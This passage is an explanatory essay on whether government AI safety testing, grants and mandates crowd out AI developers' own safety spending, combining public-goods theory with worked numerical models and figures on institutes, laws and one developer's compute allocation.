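# Does Government AI Safety Work Crowd Out Developers' Own Effort?

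## Public and private AI safety work, and how crowding out is measured

In economics, crowding out occurs when public provision of something leads private contributors to provide less of it. Textbook cases are donors who give less to a charity once it has a government grant, and companies that cut their own research budgets when they receive a subsidy. The same could happen in AI safety, where governments test advanced AI models, fund safety research and require the companies that build the models (the developers) to do safety work, while developers also run their own safety teams.

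Suppose a government spends an extra £100 million on testing AI models for danger. Total safety effort means the money, staff time and computing power that governments and developers put into evaluating models for danger, alignment research (the attempt to make models reliably do what people intend) and safeguards such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. If developers don't change their plans, the total rises by £100 million. If a developer decides that the government's testing is enough and moves some of its own testers to product work, the total rises by less, which is called crowding out. The total could also rise by more, because government testers may find a flaw that the developer then has to hire people to fix. This kind of increase in private effort is called crowding in.

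The usual measure is the crowd-out rate:

crowd-out rate = fall in private spending ÷ rise in public spending that caused it

If developers respond to the £100 million by cutting their own spending by £30 million, the crowding-out rate is 30 ÷ 100, or 30%, and total safety effort rises by £70 million. At 100%, the total does not change and the public money only changes who pays. A theorem called the neutrality result shows that the rate is exactly 100% under strict conditions. The rate is negative when public money crowds in private effort. If developers add £20 million, for example, the rate is −20% and the total rises by £120 million.

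The measured rate of crowding out depends a good deal on which budget a study counts. If a government institute takes over testing models for biological risk, and a developer moves ten people from that work to interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), the developer's spending on biological testing falls but its total safety effort does not. A study that counted only tests would find crowding out, while a study of the whole safety budget would find none. The rate also measures spending rather than protection. State testers may know things about weapons that a company does not, while the company knows how it trained the model, so £100 million more from the government and £30 million less from developers could leave the public better or worse protected than the net increase of £70 million suggests.

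### Testing, grants and mandates

In the simplest case, the government does safety work itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with over 100 technical staff. They monitor AI development, evaluate the risks models pose to national security and public safety, and work on safeguards, alignment and control (ways of limiting the harm an untrustworthy model could do). The institute tests the most powerful models before release, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI makes voluntary testing agreements with developers, evaluates models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and writes guidelines.

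AISI employs senior alumni of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so a state that hires them can reduce private effort even if no developer has decided to rely on the state.

A government can also pay others to do the work. AISI gives grants, and in July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a research fund of about £15 million with money from public bodies, charities and companies, including Anthropic. Anyone adding up public and private effort has to divide such a fund by source, because a developer's contribution is private spending even though a state body distributes it.

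The third route is a mandate, a legal duty on developers to do safety work themselves or pay for it. The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the models' risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

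California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mostly requires disclosure. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and release a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million.

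The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general. Reuters reported in December (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later.

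None of these texts specifies how much a developer must spend on safety, and they probably differ a lot in how much they can change that spending. The EU Act requires testing, whereas SB 53 requires a company to follow a plan it writes. A developer that already had such a plan can therefore comply with SB 53 at little extra cost, and a cautious lawyer might even advise it to promise less.

The crowd-out rate is also hard to use for mandates, because it divides by the change in public spending, which mandates barely affect. The practical substitute is to compare the rise in required work with the fall in the developer's other safety work. Suppose a law requires a developer to spend £50 million on testing when it already spends £40 million. If the company finds the extra £10 million by cutting alignment research, its total safety spending stays the same, even though its compliance report will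 show more testing.

### Why developers pay for safety at all

How much a developer cuts back presumably depends on why it was spending in the first place. Safety effort is partly a public good, meaning that it benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use does not leave less for others. For example, every rival can apply a published method for catching a model in a lie without making the method less useful to anyone else. Fewer disasters also benefit everyone. Amodei (2026), writing as head of Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether someone can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and on how they test them. Most of the people such an attack would harm are not the company's customers and pay nothing for its safeguards. A developer that counts only its own gains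 will therefore do too little, which is the standard argument for the state to step in. Once it does, the developer benefits from the state's contribution for free, like everyone else.

The other part of the return on safety work is private, because customers buy products they trust. The accounts of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, give some idea of what that trust is worth. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) summarises the S-1, the registration statement for the company's planned share sale. More than 1,900 customers brought in at least $1 million each over twelve months. Usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026, and much of the revenue came without any long-term commitment, so a customer alarmed by something a model did could leave quickly. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, demanded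 information from the company on product safety and security, among other things. A government test does not entirely remove these worries. A bank that gives a model access to its payment system still wants to know that the developer has done its own checks and will respond when something breaks. This private return is a reason to expect a crowd-out rate below 100%.

But the same filing warns that a severe enough AI incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. Other people bear any damage beyond a company's assets and insurance, so the company's own incentive to prevent accidents weakens at the scale governments worry about most.

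Some developers also profess aims beyond profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against this purpose and the interests of those the company affects. Such aims may not prevent crowding out, because a company that cares about the result, and not about who pays for it, has good reason to spend its money elsewhere once the state covers the work.

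### The sums involved

The most recent large public sum is an additional £120 million (about $161 million) for Britain's AISI, listed in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The money is for testing new AI systems, studying their risks and developing technical standards, but the entry does not give the number of years it covers. AISI in 2025 described its existing funding as £66 million a year. The new money would nearly triple that budget if spent in a single year, and would add about 60% a year if spread over three. The American institute, CAISI, has had far less money. Congress allotted up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024 to its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute.

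The British package also includes £100 million of public money for a new state laboratory for AI and biosecurity, which OpenAI and Anthropic support with up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models. This is weak evidence that public spending crowds in developers' safety work. The laboratory will use AI to detect biological threats, not test AI models for danger, and the credits cost the companies only the price of the computing, which may be well under their face value.

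Fewer figures are available for developers. In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that the public track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a developer allocates its computing power. According to Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), the company included computing power because it shows where a developer is putting its effort and is easier for outsiders to verify than most other inputs. The share used for safety is the figure relevant to crowding out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, while research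 driven by AI systems took about 12%.

What is 6% worth in dollars? The trade magazine R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending for the first half of 2026 at $9.74 billion, but this covers salaries as well as chips. The accounts that Franzen summarised allow a rough bound. Operating expenses came to about $17 billion:

| First half of 2026 | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Computing and infrastructure | 8.95 |
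| Personnel | 3.15 |
| Sales, marketing and partnerships | 3.17 |
| Everything else (the remainder) | about 1.7 |

Research computing must account for at least about $4.9 billion of the $9.74 billion, even if the personnel line and the remainder went entirely on research. It cannot have cost more than the whole computing bill. Six per cent of those two amounts is roughly $290 million and $540 million. If the July week was typical, which it may not have been, the computing power alone for one developer's safety work cost between those two figures over six months. AISI's extra $161 million, spread over an unspecified number of years, is between 30% and 55% of that cost.

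Safety researchers' salaries are an additional expense, and the 6% can't be used to estimate them because staff and computing power can be divided very differently. If one team of fifty people trained large models and another fifty, on equal pay, wrote test questions and read transcripts, salaries would split evenly between the teams, but computing power might split 95 to 5. If a tenth of Anthropic's personnel bill went on safety, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would add $315 million, more than the lower estimate for computing.

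Measuring safety effort also depends on what counts as safety work. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want companies to log every job that runs on their chips and disclose the totals, and they devote a supplement to distinguishing capabilities research from other research. In their sample log, they classify a program that screens for misuse as monitoring rather than research and development. If Anthropic sorts its own jobs in a similar way, the 6% excludes the filters that run on customers' traffic, which are safety effort by any ordinary standard. Work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably raises the opposite problem, since it serves both safety and sales and a company can count it as either.

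Shares are also misleading over time, because crowding out is a fall in the amount of safety work, and that amount can rise while the share falls. Josh You calculated in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold a year, from $433 million in the whole of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If research computing grew at that pace for a year while the safety share halved from 6% to 3%, the computing power used for safety would still double.

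Another approach is to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, a forum post, does this for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and finds that OpenAI's safety share is improving. But it compares DeepMind's index of papers with the other two companies' blogs, where each company sets its own standard for what to post, and the confidence intervals overlap or nearly do. According to the post, DeepMind's figure is probably the closest of the three to the real share of researchers' time. Publication counts also miss unpublished testing, which is the work a government tester would be most likely to replace.

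When a developer cuts its safety work, the effect depends on where the freed resources go. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In that model, extra safety work delays new capabilities if the computing power comes from capability research, but does not change their timing if it comes from customers. The same logic should also hold in reverse. If public testing leads a developer to shift computing power from safety work to customers, the only loss is that safety work. If the developer shifts it to capability research instead, the government has also indirectly funded the earlier arrival of dangerous capabilities, even though the crowd-out rate is the same.

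### What would have happened anyway

A crowd-out rate depends on what developers would have spent if the government had done nothing, which nobody can observe. Economists call this the counterfactual. Suppose a developer spends £100 million on safety this year and, because its business is growing, would have spent £150 million next year. The government adds £100 million of testing, and the developer spends £130 million instead. Comparing the two years shows a rise of £30 million, which looks like crowding in. But the developer spent £20 million less than it would have without the government's £100 million, so the crowd-out rate is 20%. Because the industry is growing so fast, simple before-and-after comparisons will tend to mistake crowding out for crowding in.

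They can also err the other way. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that growth slowed and the company returned to an operating loss. If Anthropic trimmed its safety teams early in 2027, the cut would come a few months after AISI's new money, but the loss would explain it at least as well as the money would.

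The timing of government spending isn't random either. Hürriyet Daily News cited security incidents during the testing of OpenAI and Anthropic models as background to the British package. Such incidents give governments and developers the same reason to spend more on safety at the same time, so both budgets rise without either causing the other. A government may also step in because it sees developers cutting back, in which case the fall in private spending caused the rise in public spending. Developers may also make agreements with each other. Anthropic expects its own measurements to shift if developers coordinate on slowing AI development, regardless of what government institutes are spending at the time.

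Better records would help with part of this. Dean and Larsen think that extra auditing measures could hold the error in computing disclosures to about 6%, even if companies tried to game them. They designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in capability research, which uses a lot of computing. It would be too imprecise to track safety work well, which took only 6% of research computing at Anthropic. Even perfect records would not show how much developers would have spent on safety without government work.

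Measuring the rest requires a comparison. In a laboratory, the experimenter can randomly assign which participants face a public contribution. Outside it, economists look for grants that rose for reasons unrelated to the donors, or for companies just above and below an eligibility threshold, and use the cases the policy missed to estimate what would have happened without it. In principle, the $500 million revenue threshold in SB 53 could be used this way. But very few companies train models of the size the law covers, and the largest American ones also deal with AISI and CAISI, so there is almost no developer without government involvement to use as a comparison.

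## When public provision replaces private provision in theory

The neutrality result began with work on charity. *Pareto optimal redistribution and private charity* (Warr, 1982) showed that donors who care about how much the poor receive will cut their gifts by a dollar for every dollar the government takes from them and gives to the poor. *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution* (Warr, 1983) proved that moving income between contributors doesn't change the total amount of the public good they provide. The same reasoning gives both results, as an example with two AI developers shows.

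### Two developers and a tax

Each developer has 100 to spend. It divides the money between safety effort and everything else it wants, which economists call consumption and which for a company means things like new products, marketing and profit. It picks the split that makes this sum as large as possible:

ln(own consumption) + 0.5 × ln(total safety)

The natural logarithm, ln, rises ever more slowly, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Total safety is the sum of both developers' spending and the state's. The 0.5 is the weight a developer gives to total safety relative to its own consumption. Each developer treats the other's spending as fixed when choosing its own, and the outcome is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither would gain by changing its choice alone.

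A developer should keep moving money into safety until the last unit is worth the same in both uses. One more unit of consumption adds 1 ÷ consumption to the sum, and one more unit of safety adds 0.5 ÷ total safety. The best split therefore satisfies the first-order condition:

1 ÷ (own consumption) = 0.5 ÷ (total safety)

In other words, each developer's consumption must be twice total safety. If each developer gives 20, it keeps 80 and the total is 40, so the condition holds. That total is too low even by the developers' own standards, because each ignores the benefit its spending brings to the other. Both would be better off if they could agree to give about 33 each, for a total of about 67.

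Now the state spends 10 on safety and taxes each developer 5 to pay for it. If both developers cut their own spending from 20 to 15, each still has 80 for consumption (100 − 5 − 15), and total safety is still 40 (15 + 15 + 10). The first-order condition therefore still holds, and neither developer wants to change its spending. Private spending falls by 10 in response to 10 of public spending, a crowd-out rate of 100%.

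Warr's 1983 proof covers any number of contributors with any mixture of tastes. The first-order condition ties each contributor's consumption to total safety and to nothing else about that contributor's finances. Everyone's consumption plus total safety must also add up to everyone's income. In the example, consumption is twice total safety for each developer, so

200 = (2 × total) + (2 × total) + total

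which makes the total 200 ÷ 5 = 40. Only the sum of the two incomes appears in this equation. If the state takes 10 from one developer and hands it to the other, they give 10 and 30, and the total stays where it was. A tax that the state spends on safety leaves the equation unchanged too, since the money comes out of the developers' incomes and goes straight into the total.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed under very weak assumptions that the equilibrium is unique, so there is no other equilibrium in which the policy works. They also looked at larger transfers, which change who contributes. For example, if 30 is moved from one developer to the other, the poorer one stops giving, the richer one gives 43, and the total rises.

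Bernheim (1986), in *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods*, extended the neutrality result to taxes on earnings, which would normally discourage people from working. Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, explain that this extension depends on timing. People in Bernheim's model decide how much to work before they decide how much to give, so they can work as much as they did before the tax and reduce their gifts by the full amount of the tax. Bernheim called the implications untenable and concluded that economists should reconsider why people contribute.

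### What the result needs

A crowd-out rate of exactly 100% depends on quite a long list of conditions. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review most of them:

- Contributors care about the total and not about who supplies it, so a unit of state work is as good to them as a unit of their own.
- Everyone who pays the tax already contributes, and nobody's tax is larger than its contribution.
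- Those taxes cover the whole cost of the public provision.
- There is one public good, or else some contributors give to more than one good and so link the groups that support each.
- The cost of a unit of the good stays the same, and the policy does not make it cheaper to give one more unit, as a matching grant would.
- Contributors know what the state provides and connect it with the taxes they pay.
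- Each contributor treats the others' contributions as fixed. Neutrality survives some departures from this, for example if everyone expects a constant response from the others.

The proof of a unique outcome also assumes that contributors would want more of the public good if they were richer.

### Who pays, and where private effort stops

Suppose general taxpayers provide the 10 and the developers pay none of it. Each developer then gives 16 and keeps 84, which is twice the new total of 42. Private spending falls by 8, so the crowd-out rate is 80%.

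The reduction is this large, even though the companies have lost nothing, because a developer that cares only about total safety spending treats the state's 10 as a gift of money. It can reduce its own safety spending and use the savings for other things. If the state had instead handed each developer 5 in cash, each would have spent 21 on safety, and the total would also have been 42. *Why Do People Give?* (Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie, 2014) calls a contributor's own income plus what others give its "social income". In the example, only a fifth of any addition to the developers' combined resources ends up in safety.

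The crowd-out rate therefore depends on how much of an extra pound a developer would spend on safety. If Anthropic would spend 6% of any extra money on safety, the same as safety's share of its research computing in July, this version of the model predicts a rate of at least 94%. Treating the two shares as equal is a large assumption. The rate also rises with the number of contributors, because each one cuts its own spending in response to whatever increase remains after the others' cuts. With six developers in the example instead of two, the rate is 92%.

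Crowding out has a limit because a developer cannot spend less than zero. If the developers pay the tax, each cuts its own spending by 5 for every 10 the state spends, and reaches zero when the state spends 40. If outsiders pay the tax, the developers reach zero when the state spends 50. After that, every further unit of public money adds a full unit to the total. A state that spends 60 gets a total of 60, compared with 40 when it spent nothing, so the average crowd-out rate is 67% even though the rate on the last 10 is zero. An estimate from a small increase in public spending could therefore be quite misleading about a large one, and vice versa.

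Andreoni and Bergstrom argue that this limit matters in practice because voluntary contributions in a large economy fall far short of the ideal amount. A government that tried to supply close to that amount would go well past the point where anyone still gave. Roberts argued in 1984 that governments tend to pass that point anyway for political reasons. In that model, elected governments transfer more to the poor than altruistic taxpayers would like, and private charity for the poor disappears. Something similar could happen with AI, since most voters bear the risk of a disaster but don't own shares in the companies. But public spending on AI safety does not seem to be near that level yet. Anthropic's safety computing alone probably costs more than Britain's new money for AISI, so developers still have plenty of safety spending they could cut.

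### Adding a private return

Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, wrote that people may give because of social pressure, guilt or sympathy, or because giving feels good, which he called a "warm glow". Economists call this mixture of motives impure altruism. Donors with such motives get something from their own gifts that a government grant can't supply. Developers similarly get a private return on their own safety work, in the form of sales, reputation and lower liability.

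To put this in the example, split the weight on safety into two parts:

ln(own consumption) + 0.25 × ln(total safety) + 0.125 × ln(own safety)

The first-order condition gains a term, because a unit of a developer's own spending now pays off twice:

1 ÷ (own consumption) = 0.25 ÷ (total safety) + 0.125 ÷ (own safety)

With these weights, each developer again starts by giving 20. The two terms on the right are equal at that point, so half the value of the last unit comes from total safety and half from the private return. When the state adds 10 and taxes each developer 5, each developer cuts back to about 17.25, so the crowd-out rate is 55%. Cutting back to 15 would restore the old total but leave each developer with too little safety work of its own.

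| What developers value | Who pays for the state's 10 | Each gives | Total safety | Crowd-out rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total safety only | Developers | 15 | 40 | 100% |
| Total safety only | Outsiders | 16 | 42 | 80% |
| Total safety and their own | Developers | 17.25 | 44.5 | 55% |
| Total safety and their own | Outsiders | 18.24 | 46.5 | 35% |

The private return also keeps private effort from falling to zero as public spending grows, because a developer that did no safety work would lose all of that return. If outsiders pay, each developer's spending falls towards about 11 but stays above it however much the state spends. The crowd-out rate falls too, from 35% on the state's first 10 to about 9% on its sixth 10. This is because a developer gains less from adding to total safety as that total grows, so its remaining effort is mostly the part it does for the private return.

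Adding developers has a similar effect. With six developers instead of two, the crowding-out rate on 10 of outside money falls from 35% to about 20%, whereas without a private return it rose from 80% to 92%. *Altruistic and Joy-of-Giving Motivations in Charitable Behavior* (Ribar and Wilhelm, 2002) examines which motive dominates as the number of donors becomes very large. For a wide class of preferences, the private motive dominates and crowding out falls to zero, apart from the effect of the tax on donors' incomes. Under other preferences, crowding out becomes complete. It remains partial in the limit only if two quantities change at exactly the same speed. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so the limit is a poor guide to them, and partial crowding out is possible.

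Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues point out that economists designed the impure altruism model to produce incomplete crowding out after studies of charities had found it, so finding it again is a weak test of the model. A better test is whether the crowding-out rate falls as others give more, because economists did not design the model to predict that. Their own experiment did find a fall. In *Crowding-out or crowding-in*, de Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking complain that "warm glow" has become a catch-all for every motive that does not respond to government support, including habit, guilt and the wish to impress. The label is easier to defend for companies, because someone could, in principle, look up a developer's private return from safety work, such as a contract that a customer would sign only after receiving a safety report.

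The exact percentages in the table depend on the logarithms and weights, and the outcomes are unique because the example is simple. Faias and Moreno-García (2025), in *On Donations*, combine pure and impure altruism in an economy with many private goods and find that the equilibrium is no longer unique.

### How well AI developers fit

The assumption about taxes is the most obviously false. Developers pay only a small part of the taxes that fund a government safety institute, and an American company pays little towards a British one. Correcting this assumption lowers the crowding-out rate only from 100% to 80% if developers care just about the total amount of safety work, and from 55% to 35% if they also benefit privately from their own. Some developers do almost no safety work, so they have little to cut, and nearly all state testing of their models adds to the total.

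Developers fit the assumption about information better than charitable donors do. According to de Wit and colleagues, donors know very little about how much government money a charity receives, which may be one reason they don't react to it. A company whose model a government institute is testing knows about the test and may see the results, but it doesn't know how much its rivals spend on safety. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* examines a related problem, in which contributors don't know one another's incomes, and finds that crowding out can then be less than, equal to or more than one for one. So secrecy makes the prediction less certain, and could make crowding out larger or smaller.

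The cost of safety work probably does change when the state enters the market, because an institute that hires scarce researchers may drive up their pay. In the earlier example, developers value only total safety and outsiders pay the 10. If the state's hiring makes all safety work 10% more expensive, each developer still spends 16 and total spending is still 42, but the money buys only as much work as 38 did before, less than the original 40. Any price rise above 5% wipes out the gain. A researcher who looked only at budgets would find a crowd-out rate of 80% with or without the price rise, and would not see that the amount of work had fallen.

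Safety effort also includes several public goods. Warr's proof does not carry over directly to two or more public goods, but Faias and colleagues describe later work in which neutrality holds as long as some contributors link the groups that fund each good. Suppose one developer pays for biological testing, a second for both testing and interpretability, and a third only for interpretability. The state taxes the third developer 10 and spends the money on biological testing. The third developer can then cut its interpretability work by 10, and the second can move 10 from testing to interpretability, which leaves total spending on each good unchanged. Someone looking only at the second developer would see its research priorities change but no fall in its spending.

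Real companies probably would not adjust this neatly. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods* suggest that when there are many public goods and each contributor is small, most will support just one, which breaks the links. Chung (2024), in *Differentiated Public Goods*, models citizens who disagree about which public goods matter and finds that government contributions do not replace private ones dollar for dollar. AI developers also disagree about which dangers deserve attention. But they are not small compared with the field, and the largest work on several kinds of safety at once, so links between the groups probably exist.

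### State work as a substitute

So far a unit of state spending has done exactly the same job as a unit of a developer's spending. To relax this, let θ (theta) be the number of units of developers' work that one unit of state work replaces. Developers who value only the total now maximise

ln(own consumption) + 0.5 × ln(developers' spending + θ × state spending)

If outsiders pay, the crowd-out rate in the two-developer example becomes 80% × θ. At θ = 0.5, the state's 10 counts as 5, each developer gives 18, and the crowd-out rate is 40%.

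State work can also be more productive than developers' own. At θ = 1.5, the crowd-out rate is 120%, each developer gives 14, and total spending falls from 40 to 38. The public is still better protected than before, because the developers' 28 and the state's 10 provide as much protection as 43 of developer spending, up from 40. In theory, then, a crowd-out rate above 100% does not prove that a government institute has made things worse.

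Suppose government experts have classified knowledge of which steps in making a biological weapon are hardest, and use it to test whether a model helps with those steps. A company without security clearances could not run this test. If it never planned to do anything similar, it has nothing to cut, and the test is better treated as a separate public good than as a weak substitute. But if the company had been running a cruder test for the same danger, the government's version could replace it entirely. A difference between the two tests does not rule out full crowding out. Dokko (2008) extended the standard theory to show that dollar-for-dollar crowding out is possible even when donors regard their own gifts and government grants as imperfect substitutes.

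### State work as a complement

Two kinds of work are complements when doing more of one raises the return on the other. Testing and repair are an example, since repairing a flaw requires finding it first, and finding it protects nobody until someone fixes it.

Suppose the state does all the testing and the developers do all the repairs. Each unit of protection takes one unit of each, so total protection equals the smaller of the two amounts. The developers have the same preferences as at the start, with a weight of 0.5 on total protection, and outsiders pay for the state's work. If the state spends 30 on testing, the developers spend 30 between them on repairs. They would spend more, but the testing has found nothing else to repair. When the state adds 10, it finds more flaws and the developers spend another 10 fixing them, so the crowd-out rate is −100%.

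The effect stops when testing reaches 40, because beyond that total another unit of protection isn't worth its cost to either developer. If the state raises its testing to 50, the developers still spend 40 on repairs and leave 10 units' worth of flaws unfixed. Complementary public work crowds in private effort only while developers think the extra protection is worth paying for. After that, a government that wants more repairs has to pay for them or require them.

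In practice, state testing will usually both replace some of a developer's own tests and create repair work. If 10 units of state testing let developers drop 4 units of their own tests but uncover flaws that take 6 units to fix, private effort rises by 2 and the crowd-out rate is −20%. If the repairs take only 1 unit, private effort falls by 3 and the rate is 30%. Whether private effort rises or falls therefore depends partly on how many flaws the developers' own testers had missed.

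Public work can also change what developers believe. De Wit and colleagues describe a similar effect in charities, where donors take a government grant as a sign that an organisation is trustworthy and so give more. A state test of an AI model would more likely work by alarming the developer. Suppose the state spends 10 of outsiders' money and its work replaces the developers' own one for one. Suppose also that developers conclude from its report that the danger is greater than they had thought, and so raise the weight they put on total safety above 0.5. The weight has to rise by a quarter, to 0.625, just to cancel the crowding out. At 0.7, each developer gives 22 and the crowd-out rate is about −44%. A reassuring report would add to the crowding out, so crowding in through information is most likely when the test results are bad.

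Crowding in can occur in theory even without complementary work or new information. Ribar and Wilhelm note that Cornes and Sandler found it to be possible within the impure altruism model itself. It happens if an increase in what others give strengthens a contributor's private motive to give by enough to outweigh its incentive to give less.

### Companies that maximise profit

A developer is a company, so it does not have a charitable donor's tastes. It may not have a fixed budget to divide either, because a firm with access to investors can raise money for anything profitable. These differences are a serious objection to the numbers so far, but less of an objection to using the model outside charity, as economists have done for years. Faias and colleagues list applications to military alliances, open-source software and the global environment, where the contributors are often governments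 or programmers with interests of their own.

One might expect profit-seeking to weaken crowding out, but the MIT notes contain a formula that points the other way. It applies to a single contributor that pays a share s of the cost of public provision:

crowd-out rate = (s × v″ + w″) ÷ (v″ + w″)

Here v″ measures how quickly an extra unit of money loses value to the contributor as it gets richer, and w″ measures how quickly an extra unit of the public good loses value as more is provided. If the contributor pays the whole cost, s is 1 and the rate is 100%, as in Warr's result. The rate is also 100%, whoever pays, if v″ is zero. This is true of a company that simply maximises profit, because an extra pound is worth the same to it however many it already has.

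The two developers show why. Suppose each now maximises

40 × ln(total safety) − own safety spending

where the first term is the profit it gains from total safety. A profit-maximiser can have such an interest even if it cares nothing for the public, because a disaster caused by a rival's model could frighten customers away from all AI products. Each developer wants the total to rise until the last unit brings in exactly 1, which happens at 40. If the state supplies 10 of this, the developers supply 30 between them. A windfall doesn't make them want more safety, in the way it did when they behaved like donors. The difference between the 100% and 80% cases therefore disappears, and with it any comfort from the fact that developers pay little of the tax.

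Adding a private return lowers the rate for profit-maximisers as well. Let each developer maximise

20 × ln(total safety) + 10 × ln(own safety) − own safety spending

The two developers again start at 20 each, and half of each one's return on its last unit of safety work comes from total safety. When the state adds 10, each developer cuts back to 17.8, the total rises to 45.6, and the crowd-out rate is 44% regardless of who pays. When returns are logarithmic, as here, the crowd-out rate on the first small amount of public money equals the share of the last unit's return that comes from total safety. If nine-tenths of what a developer gains from its last pound of safety work comes from protecting its own sales and reputation, crowding out starts at about 10%.

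This makes the private return the most important thing to find out about a developer, but nobody outside the companies has good figures for it. It will vary with the type of work. Stopping a chatbot from leaking customer data mostly protects the company that sells the chatbot, while research on controlling far more capable future models mostly helps everyone else and may not earn the company any income for years. The model therefore predicts more crowding out for basic alignment research than for product safeguards, provided the state's work is an equally good substitute for both.

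The calculation assumes that state work adds to total safety without adding to the developer's private return. But a state test of a developer's own model can do both, because it may find a fault before customers do or give the company a result to show to buyers. State testing can therefore crowd out spending even by a developer that has no interest in total safety and tests its model only to avoid losing business. If £10 of state testing replaces £4 of testing that this developer would otherwise have paid for, its spending falls by £4 and the crowd-out rate is 40%.

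Actual developers are also not pure profit-maximisers with unlimited funds. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation. A developer short of chips or experienced researchers must take them from one project to supply another, and it will give up its less valuable projects first. Each further chip it moves to safety then displaces more valuable work than the last, much as consumption became more valuable to the developers in the first example as they gave more of it up. State testing that frees some of those chips again acts like a gift of income, and the developer may put some of them back into safety. The donor model, with its fixed budget of 100, may describe such a company better than a model in which it can buy whatever is profitable.

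## Models of mandates and subsidies for AI developers

With a mandate, the government requires safety work rather than doing it. The mandate directly affects only companies that would otherwise do less than the law requires. It affects other companies indirectly, because they can now expect those companies to meet the requirement.

The two developers from the previous section, who value only their own consumption and total safety, start by giving 20 each. A law that requires 15 from each changes nothing, but one that requires 25 raises the total from 40 to 50 with no crowding out. Each developer would like to give less in response to the other's larger contribution, but the law forbids it. Requiring 33 from each would produce the total of about 67 that both prefer but can't reach by acting separately.

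Now suppose the law requires 30 from one developer and doesn't cover the other, perhaps because it is abroad. The uncovered developer can rely on those 30, so it cuts its own contribution from 20 to 13.3. The total rises only from 40 to 43.3, because this cut offsets two-thirds of the extra work.

The same gap can arise within a single product. An upstream developer trains a general model, a downstream firm adapts it for hospitals or travel agents, and a law may cover either or both.

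### A weak floor on downstream firms

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a regulator, an upstream developer and a downstream firm. They move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for one or both companies.
2. The companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The upstream developer brings the model to some level of safety.
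4. The downstream firm raises that level further, or leaves it alone.
5. The product goes on sale and the companies split the revenue as agreed.

Either company can walk away, and then both earn nothing. In the simplest version safety is the product's only attribute and revenue is proportional to it. Costs are quadratic, so adding twice as much safety costs four times as much. With every cost and revenue parameter set to 1 and the revenue split equally, the payoffs are:

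upstream payoff = 0.5 × (final safety) − (upstream addition)²

downstream payoff = 0.5 × (final safety) − (downstream addition)²

Without regulation, each company adds safety until the next unit costs as much as the 0.5 it brings in. Each company therefore adds 0.25 and earns 0.1875, and final safety is 0.50.

Suppose the regulator now requires the downstream firm to deliver a safety level of at least 0.49, which the product already exceeds. The upstream developer can now add no safety itself, knowing that the downstream firm, which would have stopped at 0.25 on its own, must reach 0.49. Final safety then falls to 0.49. The upstream developer collects 0.245 and pays no safety costs, while the downstream firm is left with about 0.005, which is still better than not participating.

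A floor of 0.40 does more damage. The upstream developer would lose 0.05 in revenue by adding nothing but save 0.0625 in costs, so it adds nothing and safety ends at 0.40. If the floor is below 0.375, the lost revenue outweighs the saving and the floor has no effect.

| Floor | Upstream adds | Downstream adds | Final safety | Upstream payoff | Downstream payoff | Joint spending on safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
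| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.125 |
| Downstream 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
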